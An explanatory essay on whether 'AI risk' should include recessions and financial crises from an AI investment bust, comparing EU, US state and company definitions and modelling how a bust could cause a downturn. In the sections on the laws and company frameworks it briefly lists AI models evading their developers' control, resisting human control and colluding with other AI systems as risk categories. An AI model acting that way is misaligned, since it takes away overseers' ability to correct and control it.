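# Whether AI risk should include recessions and financial crises

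## The decision and the terms it needs

"AI risk" has two meanings. AI safety researchers mostly mean harm from AI systems themselves, through malfunction, malicious use or loss of human control. Central bankers and investors mostly mean economic harm, such as a recession after a collapse in AI spending. Duncan Weldon compared the two in *AI Risks* (25 September 2026), a Clark Center Forum column written for a research centre at the University of Chicago's business school.

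Public discussion that month was about extinction. On 8 September, several current and former employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned of the dangers of its technology (Welch, 2026, *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*). One Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10% (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected a fairly gradual and manageable transition, now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon (Semafor, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Reporters had to explain p(doom), insiders' shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives estimates from Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% to Roman Yampolskiy's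 99.99%, though Hinton himself called such numbers a wild guess. Some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society.

Weldon replied that, whether or not one takes the extinction scenario seriously, there are "plenty of other AI-related risks that few can afford to ignore". (He also mentioned the cynics' view that AI companies about to sell shares to the public have a motive to talk up how powerful their products are.) He meant financial risks, and described three worries that had alternated in the markets over the previous 18 to 24 months.

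For a long time investors feared that AI would not work as well as its makers hoped and that the money spent on it would be wasted. Early in 2026 they feared that it worked too well, and shares in software firms plunged because AI might take over their business. The Clark Center Forum's *A New Kind of AI Worry* discussed a fictional future in which machines take white-collar jobs and pundits speak of "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy. By September investors had a more old-fashioned worry, that AI companies' shares cost too much, a few companies make up too much of the market, and suppliers fund their own customers, an arrangement called circular financing. These fears overlapped. In February, while software shares were falling, Microsoft's shares were also down nearly 9% since the company had reported a 65% rise in quarterly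 capital spending, according to Axios' *Investors are falling out of love with AI* (2026).

Weldon worried less about investors losing money than about the boom having grown large enough to endanger the whole economy. Hyperscalers, the companies that run very large data centres and rent out computing power, looked set to invest about $800 billion in 2026. He quoted a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI investment would rise from 1.8% of US output in 2026 to 2.8% in 2028, which is within the range of 2% to 5% that earlier technology build-outs reached at their peaks. That is only partly reassuring, because railways and the internet were build-outs of this kind, and Weldon used both as examples of transformative technologies that investors overpriced.

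### What depends on the scope

No one has authority over the term "AI risk", so several groups must each decide what it covers: legislators who draft AI laws, officials who keep risk registers, researchers who design surveys or run databases of AI incidents, and staff who write safety policies at AI companies. A legal definition determines what a company must assess and report. The EU's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on the makers of models with "systemic risk". If a company's safety policy counted an economic crash among the harms to prevent, the company might have to examine its own borrowing and its contracts with chip suppliers, as well as its models' ability to help with weapons. The managers of an incident database would need a rule for which layoffs or market falls to record.

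The definition of AI risk can also affect research funding. *'We are driving in the fog'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 200 economists and 16 Nobel laureates called for urgent work to understand what AI is doing to the economy. A foundation could pay for that work from its AI risk budget if the term covers economic harm. Otherwise, it would have to fund the work under another heading.

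Surveys show how much confusion a loose term can cause. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, regularly asks its market contacts which shocks worry them. Its *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* reports that more of them named AI in the spring of 2026 than in the previous autumn. The share rose from 50% that spring to 87% in November, an increase that made the headline of International Business Times' *AI Poses Biggest Threat To Financial System And Wider Global Economy* (2026). The answers were largely about high share valuations, AI-driven cyberattacks and complicated forms of AI financing, according to 樊 (2026) in *美联储重磅报告*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. But a reader who knows "AI risk" from the extinction debate could think that most of Wall Street fears rogue machines. Safety researchers would also count AI-driven cyberattacks, as a form of misuse, but overpriced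 shares are a different kind of problem, and the 87% figure doesn't show how many respondents had each in mind. The survey also treats cyberattacks as a separate risk, so a respondent who fears AI-driven attacks could reasonably have named either.

Public attention to AI risk also shifts quickly. In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) described a public that had stopped discussing the end of the world and begun using AI to plan children's birthday parties. Less than six months later, extinction was back in the headlines. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called such swings unfortunate because fashion does not affect the technology and real danger was considerably closer in 2026 than in 2023. If "AI risk" also covers share prices, the term will be in the news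 whenever markets fall, and readers will have to work out which danger a headline is about.

### Recession, financial crisis and systemic risk

A recession is a broad fall in economic activity that lasts more than a few months. The United States had one in 2001, after internet shares collapsed. A financial crisis is a breakdown in which banks, funds or markets stop supplying credit and payment services normally, as they did in 2008. According to the Taipei Times (2026), banks had packaged risky mortgages into securities and sold them to pension funds and foreign investors, who used them as collateral for further borrowing. When house prices fell, banks discovered that they held worthless securities, and lending froze. The newspaper contrasted this with a bust in share prices that did not lead to widespread defaults, a credit freeze or the need for huge bailouts.

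A recession and a financial crisis can each happen without the other, and economists who study the AI boom try to distinguish them. Bivens, in *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, estimated that AI-related spending might be adding a bit under one percentage point to US growth, partly because people whose shares have gone up spend more. Losing that contribution would weaken the economy directly. He listed financial fragility as a further worry. Whether a bust would spread to the banks depends on who has lent the money, and finance professors disagree about the risk. In a panel presented in Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* (2026), Jonathan Parker of MIT argued that when chip suppliers lend to chip buyers, more of the risk stays inside the AI sector and out of banks and pension funds. Darrell Duffie of Stanford thought that the feedback between providers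 and users of funding makes the system more fragile. Both could be right if this circular financing makes a bust more likely but a banking crisis less likely.

"Systemic risk" has two technical meanings. In finance, it is the risk that trouble in one part of the financial system spreads and damages the wider economy. The Atlanta Fed's *Policy Session 4* (2026), a panel on AI in financial markets, used it this way when it asked how AI models affect market stability and whether common models could produce new forms of herding. If many funds relied on similar models and all sold at once, that would be systemic risk in this sense. In the EU AI Act, the term means a large-scale risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, such as the risk that a model could help someone build a biological weapon. A central banker and an AI regulator can therefore agree that AI poses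 a systemic risk while talking about different things.

### AI risk in the narrow and the broad sense

In the narrow sense, AI risk is the chance of harm from what an AI system does or is used to do, such as misuse, accident or loss of control. An AI agent that attacks a power grid while evading human oversight is an example. In the broad sense, AI risk is the chance of any serious harm that would not have happened, or would have been smaller, without AI or the AI industry. This includes a recession that follows an investment bust, which is a sharp fall in AI spending and AI-related asset prices. For example, hyperscalers might cancel their data-centre orders and a recession might follow, even if every AI system works perfectly.

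The narrow sense excludes harms because of their cause, whatever kind of damage they do, so it still includes some economic harm. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) lists financial markets alongside cars, hospitals and weapons platforms as places where failures of fragile machine learning could do great harm. In a May 2024 speech, Gita Gopinath, then second-in-command at the International Monetary Fund, said that discussion of AI's risks had largely concerned privacy, security and misinformation, and that people were overlooking how AI could turn an ordinary downturn into a much deeper crisis. *IMF official delivers stark warning on AI's potential* (Ma, 2024) reports her three examples. In the first, trading models might all rush into safe assets, treat the falling prices as confirmation and sell more. In the second, models that plan inventories might make large errors because their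 training data was out of date. Both harms come from what a system does, so they fit the narrow sense. In the third, companies lay off workers in a downturn and replace them with automation. On a large enough scale, this would be a displacement shock, a fall in employment and consumer demand because AI does work that people were paid for. This example is borderline because the harm comes from what employers use AI to do, but nothing has gone wrong with the system and nobody has used it for a purpose its makers would object to.

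### Accident, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that AI policy researchers mostly divided risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse is the unethical use of AI, most clearly when it is malicious, such as making fake videos for political disruption or using drones as flying bombs. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, and so to a culprit or a faulty machine.

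Zwetsloot and Dafoe also wanted a structural perspective, which looks at how technology changes the situation in which people act. Their example was the role of Europe's railways in the First World War. On one prominent but disputed reading, the railways helped cause the war because interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. AI might have a similar effect if it helped states find each other's hidden nuclear forces, since a government that feared losing its deterrent would be under pressure to strike early.

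Structure also influences AI. Careers and competition had a good deal to do with a 2018 accident in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected her early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside its competitors and because they needed to impress a new chief executive.

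Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish the perspectives by asking what would have had to be different. In cases of misuse or accident, one person's better motives or greater care could have reduced the risk substantially, but in a structural case, changing one person's behaviour would barely change the risk. They compare structural cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

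An investment bust does not fit well into the categories of misuse or accident. As interest.co.nz pointed out, people can adopt AI tools widely and keep a data centre busy without producing enough cash to service its owners' debts, because revenues are uncertain while repayment dates are fixed. The same article cites David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia, who estimates that about $750 billion of hyperscaler spending in one year must bring in about $1.5 trillion from end customers over the life of the equipment to pay for itself. If customers spend less than that, there is no malicious user to stop or faulty model to repair, and one lender becoming more cautious would change little while the others kept lending.

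So an investment bust looks like a structural risk, though it stretches the category. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's economic examples, monopoly and labour displacement, come from the use of AI in society, as does their example of lost privacy. A bust could come from AI that hardly anyone uses. The railway examples differ in the same way, since Zwetsloot and Dafoe's railways did harm by operating, while Weldon's did harm through their share prices and could have done so even if no trains had run.

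Structural risk is also hard to separate from neighbouring categories. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later essay that builds on Zwetsloot and Dafoe, notes that reserving the label for risks where structural causes are "especially important" gives the category vague boundaries. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said that people hold Boeing responsible for the 737 MAX accidents, whereas "structural" suggests to him that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. If he is right about the word, a crash that follows reckless lending is not purely structural either.

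### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about whether a downturn is an AI risk often go wrong because people answer one question and take themselves to have answered another.

Whether AI could cause a downturn is a question for evidence and economic theory. US macroeconomists surveyed at the end of November 2026 picked a collapse in AI spending as the most likely cause of the next recession, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026). Choosing a cause doesn't imply that they thought a recession was likely, and their most common guess for when the next one would begin was 2029 or later. EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) reported that the consultancy expected a retreat in AI investment to slow US growth without causing a recession, provided that demand for AI services stays firm. Capital Economics thought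 equipment suppliers such as Taiwan and Korea would be affected more. John Cochrane of Stanford, in the Chicago Booth Review panel, agreed that the economy has bet heavily on AI but saw the largest dangers in shocks that hit many industries at once, such as war.

Whether to call such a downturn an AI risk is a choice about how to define the term, which no forecast can settle. Two people can agree that an AI bust has a 20% chance of causing a recession and still disagree about the label, because one wants "AI risk" to cover everything AI brings about and the other wants it to cover only what AI systems do.

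If a recession counts as an AI risk, we still have to decide whether the people who deal with other AI risks should deal with it too. Falling house prices set off the crisis of 2008, and many people called it a housing crisis, but people didn't expect building inspectors to prevent the next one. For a recession that follows a fall in AI spending, the Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* recommends the usual remedies, which don't require any knowledge of how a language model works. It calls for the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates and for Congress and the president to send aid to struggling families.

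Some threats require expertise in both finance and AI. Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook said that "the urgency is real" for policymakers who must respond to AI's threats to financial stability. Stanford (2026), reporting her remarks, lists algorithmic trading, the debt that finances data centres and cyberattacks among those threats. A bank supervisor can assess the debt without help but will want AI specialists to help with the cyberattacks. Dafoe (2022), in *AI Governance*, argues that the field should have an "expansive ambitious scope", which would bring economists in. That argument concerns who should work together, and accepting it doesn't require using the term "AI risk" for everything they work on.

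The case for handling recessions and financial crises separately rests partly on the possibility of recovery. In a talk that the Australian Treasury (2026) published, Andrew Leigh observed that recovery is possible after recessions and financial crises, as it is after floods and wars, though economists rarely say so. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and neither allows recovery. Governments can learn from one recession how to handle the next, but people who work on extinction will get no such practice. A crash could still matter to them as a risk factor, which makes a catastrophe more likely without being one itself.

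## What present definitions include

A definition of AI risk can exclude recessions by leaving out economic damage altogether or by counting it only when it has certain causes. Most definitions that lawmakers and AI companies now use do the latter. Three cases help show what each definition covers: an investment bust that leads to a recession, a displacement shock, and a market crash that begins when AI trading programs all sell at once.

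### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, defines "risk" as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it is, which would easily cover a recession. But the heaviest duties on model makers depend on the narrower term "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, sets three conditions for a systemic risk. First, it must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that at least equal those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Second, it must have a significant impact on the Union market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Third, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the line of businesses that build on a model and on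 one another's products. In September 2026, a reference site on the Act run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, still showed the same opening words for the definition.

A deep recession would meet the condition about impact on any ordinary reading, but it would be odd to call an investment bust a risk "specific to" high capabilities. A bust comes from share prices, debts and cancelled orders, and it becomes more likely if models turn out to be less capable than investors had hoped. Nobody would have lent so much money if the most advanced models didn't exist, but investors have overbuilt railways too. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, also treats systemic risks as the "result" of "particularly high capabilities".

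A displacement shock fits the definition better. If employers replace staff because a new model can do work that older models could not, the harm depends on frontier capabilities and spreads through the businesses that build the model into their products. The trading crash is harder to classify. A program that can only trade is not a general-purpose model. Funds might instead use agents that run on a frontier model, but much simpler programs can also all sell at the same moment, so the danger isn't clearly specific to frontier models.

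The Act's definition of systemic risk does not contain the word "economic", but Recital 110 does. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) quotes the recital at length. The recital's examples of systemic risk include negative effects on "public and economic security" and a chain reaction that harms a whole city or field of activity. In EU policy, economic security usually refers to supply chains and dependence on foreign powers, but the recital does not restrict it to those. A lawyer arguing that the Act covers a financial crisis would probably start with this recital, but would still have to connect the crisis to what the models can do.

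The Act's separate definition of a "serious incident" is looser about causes in that it includes indirect ones. It covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious injury, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. A trading system that malfunctioned and wiped out its clients' savings might qualify, if lost savings are harm to property. An investment bust would not qualify, even with indirect causes included, because it can happen without any AI system malfunctioning.

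### The Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice gives model makers the detail they need beyond the Act's definition. Companies can voluntarily sign the Code as a way of meeting their obligations under the Act. Independent experts led the drafting for the European Commission. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute publishes online, covers systemic risk and has two lists that treat economic harm quite differently.

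The broad list has five types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Signatories must draw on a long set of examples when they write down the risks their model might pose. The examples include major accidents, non-human welfare, the concentration of power and "economic security", so signatories have to give economic harm at least some thought.

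The short list contains the risks that every signatory must identify as systemic, whatever its own analysis turns up. There are four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

None of the four is economic, although a cyberattack on banks could have severe economic effects.

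Whether a risk from the broad list becomes a systemic risk depends on its characteristics. A financial crisis has nearly all of the characteristics the Code calls "contributing". It develops quickly, one failure sets off others, the damage is hard to reverse, and a few institutions can harm everyone else. However, the "essential" characteristics repeat the Act's three conditions, so a crisis with no link to high-impact capabilities does not qualify, even if it has every contributing characteristic.

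The Code also lists possible sources of systemic risk, which again are mostly features of a model or of how people deploy it. They include the ability to operate autonomously, a tendency to collude with other AI systems, and the number of users. They also include "mis-coordination" between AI systems, which would describe the trading crash well. The list doesn't mention a data-centre owner's debts, though it isn't meant to be complete.

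In a statement that accompanies the text, the experts who chaired the drafting called the link to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the Act's definition. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations, and they asked the Commission to state clearly that the obligations apply only to risks specific to the frontier. On that reading, a chip supplier that lends money to its customers has no duties under this part of the Code, even if circular financing brings the economy down. A displacement shock could still qualify under "economic security", but the model's maker would have to decide that its own product posed such a risk, and it would have obvious reasons not to.

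### California, New York and Illinois

Unlike the EU, three US states have passed laws that list the events that count. California did so first, in a 2025 law known as SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law applies to developers of frontier models, which are models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. To count as a "catastrophic risk", the harm must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.

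A billion dollars is a low bar for an economic shock. Hyperscalers looked set to invest about 800 times as much in 2026 alone, so almost any investment bust would clear it if size were all that mattered. But the damage must also arise from "a single incident involving a frontier model doing any of the following", and three kinds of conduct follow:

- giving expert-level help to someone who is making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
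- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

An investment bust involves none of the listed conduct and is hardly a single incident. In a displacement shock, the models do what employers ask, which isn't on the list either. The trading crash would count only if a model had, for example, escaped its user's control or stolen money.

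Even when an event qualifies, most of its economic damage may not count. The law covers intangible property, which would ordinarily include shares, but it excludes "loss of value of equity". Suppose a model escapes its developer's control, attacks a stock exchange and steals money, and share prices fall by a trillion dollars. The stolen money would count towards the $1 billion threshold, but the fall in share prices would not. Wages and output lost in a later recession would not count either, since they are not property in the usual sense. It is less clear whether losses on bonds and loans count. The exclusion mentions only equity, so a bank might argue that a defaulted loan is lost property.

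The legislature narrowed the financial wording as the bill progressed. An earlier draft, described in a California State Assembly committee analysis, counted "damage to rights in money or property" and set the casualty threshold at 100 people. The final version has a lower casualty threshold but no longer mentions rights in money. One likely reason for the equity exclusion is that a large AI company's market value can fall by more than $1 billion on an ordinary bad day. Without the exclusion, a fairly minor incident could legally count as a catastrophe because it led investors to sell their shares.

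Starting in 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend annual updates to the definitions of "frontier developer" and "frontier model", but not "catastrophic risk". The legislature may revise that definition itself. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reported in December that lawmakers wanted to review the law less than a year after it took effect.

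New York copied California's approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That version replaced a 2025 text, and its definition of catastrophic risk is the same as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* excludes equity losses in a separate section. The law will take effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must register with the state by then, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. An office within New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will run it. The office will collect companies' reports on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but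 the Act gives it no reason to ask those companies about their debts.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed a law largely modelled on the other two, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reported. Most of the Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls the law's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those in the other two. The firm considers the three laws together a national standard in practice, because the developers of the most advanced models operate in all three states. If so, the standard American definition of catastrophic AI risk excludes both an investment bust and a displacement shock.

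### Company safety policies

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, as the law defines them. Companies may go further than the law requires. The leading developers had published safety frameworks before any law required them to, and some contain economic thresholds far higher than California's.

OpenAI's definition is the clearest example. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework aimed to prevent "severe harm", which meant the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. US output is roughly $30 trillion a year, so a recession that cost 1% of a year's output would do about $300 billion of damage. On its own, this definition could suggest that OpenAI's safety work included preventing recessions.

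OpenAI's framework applied its threshold for severe harm to model capabilities in three "tracked categories": biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tested its models for these capabilities and tied its safeguards to the results. A model that put a million people out of work would therefore not fall into any tracked category, though one that helped someone shut down a payment system could do severe harm in the framework's sense.

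The same version gave five criteria for tracking a capability. The harm it could cause had to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (meaning that people could not have caused it with the tools of 2021), and either instantaneous or irremediable. An investment bust does badly on these criteria. Investment busts happened long before 2021, testers cannot find one by examining a model, and governments have remedies such as interest-rate cuts. A displacement shock does somewhat better, since AI could replace workers on a scale that earlier software could not. It is much more doubtful that the shock would be irremediable, which depends on how fast the jobs went and how governments responded.

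Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, used a similar dollar figure and was more explicit about causation. It defined catastrophic risks as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have occurred without it. The last condition resembles AI risk in the broad sense, but requiring direct causation excludes most of what the broad sense would add. For example, it excludes a recession after an AI investment bust because no model directly causes the recession, even though it might not have happened without AI.

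Google DeepMind also organised its Frontier Safety Framework around dangerous capabilities. The September 2025 version covered weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, the automation of AI research, and models that might resist human control, but it had no economic category.

These policies don't cover everything the companies regard as dangerous. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei discussed economic disruption as one of the major risks from powerful AI, focusing on job losses. A chief executive can worry about mass unemployment and still leave it out of the company's policy for releasing models, because that policy needs a test that a model can pass or fail.

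### Scientific surveys

Researchers who catalogue risks don't have to design such tests, and their lists are wider. Uuk and colleagues reviewed how academic writers describe systemic risks from AI. Their search found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts, and the team eventually kept 86 documents, from which they drew 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources of it.

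One of the 13 categories, "Economy", covers economic disruptions ranging from large effects on the labour market to broader changes, which could lead to greater wealth inequality, "instability in the financial system", the exploitation of workers or other economic harm. Financial crises are covered explicitly, and recessions fit under the references to the labour market and to economic disruption in general. The list, which also includes loss of control and warfare, is alphabetical, so its order does not indicate how serious each danger is.

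The 50 sources describe routes to a crisis, several of which concern finance. AI's ability to recognise patterns could feed financial bubbles by reinforcing market trends, and its use in trading could make markets more volatile. Heavy reliance on AI in critical sectors such as finance could add to the problems caused by a system's size, speed and interconnections. If one model becomes dominant, its failure could affect everyone who uses it. The sources also list AI's ability to automate jobs and its gradual replacement of people in other roles.

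All of these are effects of AI systems in operation. For example, the bubbles are inflated by trading models and could form in housing or oil as easily as in technology shares. The survey's 50 sources do not include excessive investment in AI itself, though an investment bust could also produce the financial instability that the category names. The nearest sources are winner-take-all markets and competitive races between developers, where the concern is concentrated advantage and neglected safety.

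The survey's date and method may explain part of that gap. Uuk and colleagues tested their search in May 2024, before the fears about AI borrowing that dominated the markets in 2026. They looked for phrases such as "existential risk", "systemic crisis" and "societal impact" next to terms for AI, so the search would have missed an economist's paper on AI and unemployment that used none of these phrases. The survey describes risks without judging whether any of them is plausible. This first version relied on a rapid review and included many documents that had not been peer reviewed. It is good evidence that academics call financial instability a systemic risk of AI, but it doesn't show how likely that risk is.

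In their survey, Uuk and colleagues quote and adopt the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, then interpret it to mean large-scale threats to entire societies or economies. In practice, this drops the Act's condition about high-impact capabilities. Their list of risks therefore includes financial instability, while none of the four mandatory risks in the Code of Practice is economic. They also found that systemic risks from AI tend to be cumulative, more like climate change than a sudden event, which fits a slow loss of jobs much better than a bank run.

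The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large international group of experts, has a narrower economic section. It sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, the last of which covers labour-market impacts and risks to human autonomy. A displacement shock would count as a labour-market impact, but no category covers a financial crisis. The first edition, published in January 2025, came closer to finance in a section on market concentration, which warned that banks and hospitals might depend on the same few AI systems and fail together if one had a flaw. Both editions use "systemic" to mean roughly the effects of widespread use across society, which differs from its meaning in the AI Act.

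The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database of risks taken from other researchers' frameworks. Peter Slattery, who led it, also co-wrote the Uuk survey. One of the repository's seven broad domains is socioeconomic and environmental harm, with subdomains that include inequality and declining job quality, the concentration of power, and the devaluation of human work. Neither recession nor financial crisis has a subdomain. The repository also classifies risks by cause, recording whether a human or an AI was responsible and whether the harm was intentional. An investment bust could easily be classified as an unintended harm caused by humans, but it would still need a subdomain.

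### Economic loss as a measure and as an event

Many of these texts measure harm in money. The state laws do, OpenAI and Anthropic have done so, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković did so in their threshold for a global catastrophe. Far fewer texts count an economy-wide shock among the events they measure, and most of those are surveys, which impose no duties on anyone. Among the texts with practical consequences for companies, the Code's broad list comes closest, but it leaves the signatory to decide whether to include such a shock.

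Changing the dollar thresholds would therefore make little difference. Even if California lowered its threshold to $1 million, a recession after an investment bust would not qualify. To include one, a drafter would have to rewrite the part of the definition about cause. That would take more than a small amendment, because these laws and policies mostly apply to companies that develop models, and the people who could prevent a bust include lenders and data-centre owners who may never have trained a model.

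These sources also treat the two main kinds of downturn differently. All three surveys clearly include displacement shocks, and the AI Act at least arguably does, because such shocks come from what AI can do. Investment busts have almost no place in any of these sources.

| Definition | Harm covered | Cause required | Does a downturn qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Significant impact on the EU market, including through harm to society | High-impact capabilities of general-purpose models | Investment bust: no. Displacement shock: arguably. Trading crash: doubtful |
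| EU AI Act, serious incident | Death or injury, infrastructure disruption, rights breaches, harm to property or the environment | Incident or malfunction of an AI system | Only a trading crash, if financial losses are harm to property |
| Code of Practice, broad list | Five types of risk, with economic security as an example | Same as for systemic risk in the Act | Displacement shock: possibly, if the signatory decides so |
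| Code of Practice, short list | Four specified risks, none economic | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattack or manipulation | No, though a listed risk could lead to a downturn |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property loss, excluding equity | Single incident in which a frontier model does something on the list | No, though an attack that sets off a downturn could qualify |
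| OpenAI framework, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Capability in one of three tracked categories | No, unless a tracked capability causes it |
| Anthropic policy, September 2023 | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, as examples | Direct causation by an AI model | Investment bust: no. Displacement shock: doubtful. Trading crash: possibly |
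| Google DeepMind framework, September 2025 | Severe harm from dangerous capabilities | Capability in one of the listed areas | No economic category |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Wide range, including labour-market impacts | Malicious use, malfunction or widespread use | Displacement shock: yes. Financial crisis: no heading |
| Uuk and colleagues | 13 categories, including financial instability | Any of 50 sources in the literature | Yes, though AI overinvestment is not a listed source |
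| MIT AI Risk Repository | Seven domains, including socioeconomic harm | Human or AI, intentional or not | Displacement shock: yes. Recession and financial crisis: no subdomain |

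## Downturns from the AI investment boom

Most of these laws and company policies leave out investment busts, which can begin when AI companies earn less than investors expected. Several steps lie between disappointing earnings and a recession, and the process can stop at any of them. A financial crisis requires further steps.

### From disappointing earnings to a recession

A bust would probably begin with news that makes investors doubt AI companies' future profits. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026), an account of the European Central Bank's November review of financial stability, gives competition from cheaper AI models and concerns about financing as two possible triggers. Share prices depend on the profits investors expect in later years, so they can fall as soon as forecasts change, even if no company has made a loss.

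The Federal Reserve's November 2026 report on financial stability found that the extra return investors wanted for holding shares instead of safe bonds was near the low end of its historical range, according to 樊. When that extra return is small, even a modest loss of confidence can cause a large fall in share prices.

Many people who never chose to invest in AI would lose money if technology stocks fell. According to Econbrowser, technology companies account for between a third and a half of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, depending on the definition of "technology". Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026) reported that the European Central Bank called this "extreme market concentration". If technology companies make up 40% of the index and their stock prices halve while all others hold steady, the index falls by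 20%, and so does every pension fund that tracks it.

Households spend less when they lose wealth. Economists commonly estimate the effect at a few cents of yearly spending for each dollar lost. At three cents, a loss of $10 trillion would cut spending by $300 billion a year, or about 1% of US output. Gita Gopinath has estimated that a crash on the dot-com scale could cost American households about $20 trillion. Rich households own most of the shares and can more easily keep spending when prices fall, so three cents may be too high. The cuts also take time, since people don't usually change their spending after one bad day in the markets.

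Meanwhile, AI companies start cancelling data centres. Lower share prices make it more expensive for them to raise money, and their shareholders want them to stop spending it. Growth depends on how much investment changes from one year to the next. In the Goldman Sachs forecast that Clark Center Forum quoted, AI investment rises from 1.8% of US output in 2026 to 2.5% in 2027, which would add roughly 0.7 percentage points to demand. If companies kept spending at its 2026 level, that 0.7 points would disappear. If they halved it, they would subtract another 0.9 points, leaving demand 1.6% of output lower than in the forecast.

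With the 1% cut in household spending, the total is about 2.6%. The US economy grows by roughly 2% in an ordinary year, so a shock of this size could make it shrink. But much of the equipment is imported. If half of the cancelled spending would have gone to imports, the domestic loss would be only about 1.8%, and the economy might just keep growing. These rough estimates leave out any help from the government, as well as the builders and electricians who lose their jobs and cut their own spending. Fairly small changes in the assumptions reverse the answer, which may explain why well-informed people can disagree about whether a bust would cause a recession.

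The consultancy Capital Economics expects a slowdown without a recession, partly because of the point about imports. EconoTimes gives two further reasons for the consultancy's view. Data-centre projects take a long time, so spending would not stop all at once, and technology companies have hired few people whom they could now lay off. However, Econbrowser reports that at the start of December hyperscalers planned $500 billion more capital spending than in 2026, and this increase would leave spending with further to fall in a bust.

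Central banks normally respond to a recession by cutting interest rates. That would have been awkward in late 2026. Higher energy prices had pushed up inflation, and major central banks were raising rates, according to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026). A bust would lower inflation because people would buy less, but a central bank might wait to see inflation fall before cutting rates.

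All of this could take place while banks go on lending as usual. The result would be a recession without a financial crisis.

### Where a share-price fall becomes a financial crisis

An investor who buys $100 of shares with savings loses $50 if the shares halve in value, but owes nobody anything. If the investor had borrowed $80 of the $100, selling the shares would raise only $50 towards repaying the loan. The lender would lose $30 if the investor had no other money.

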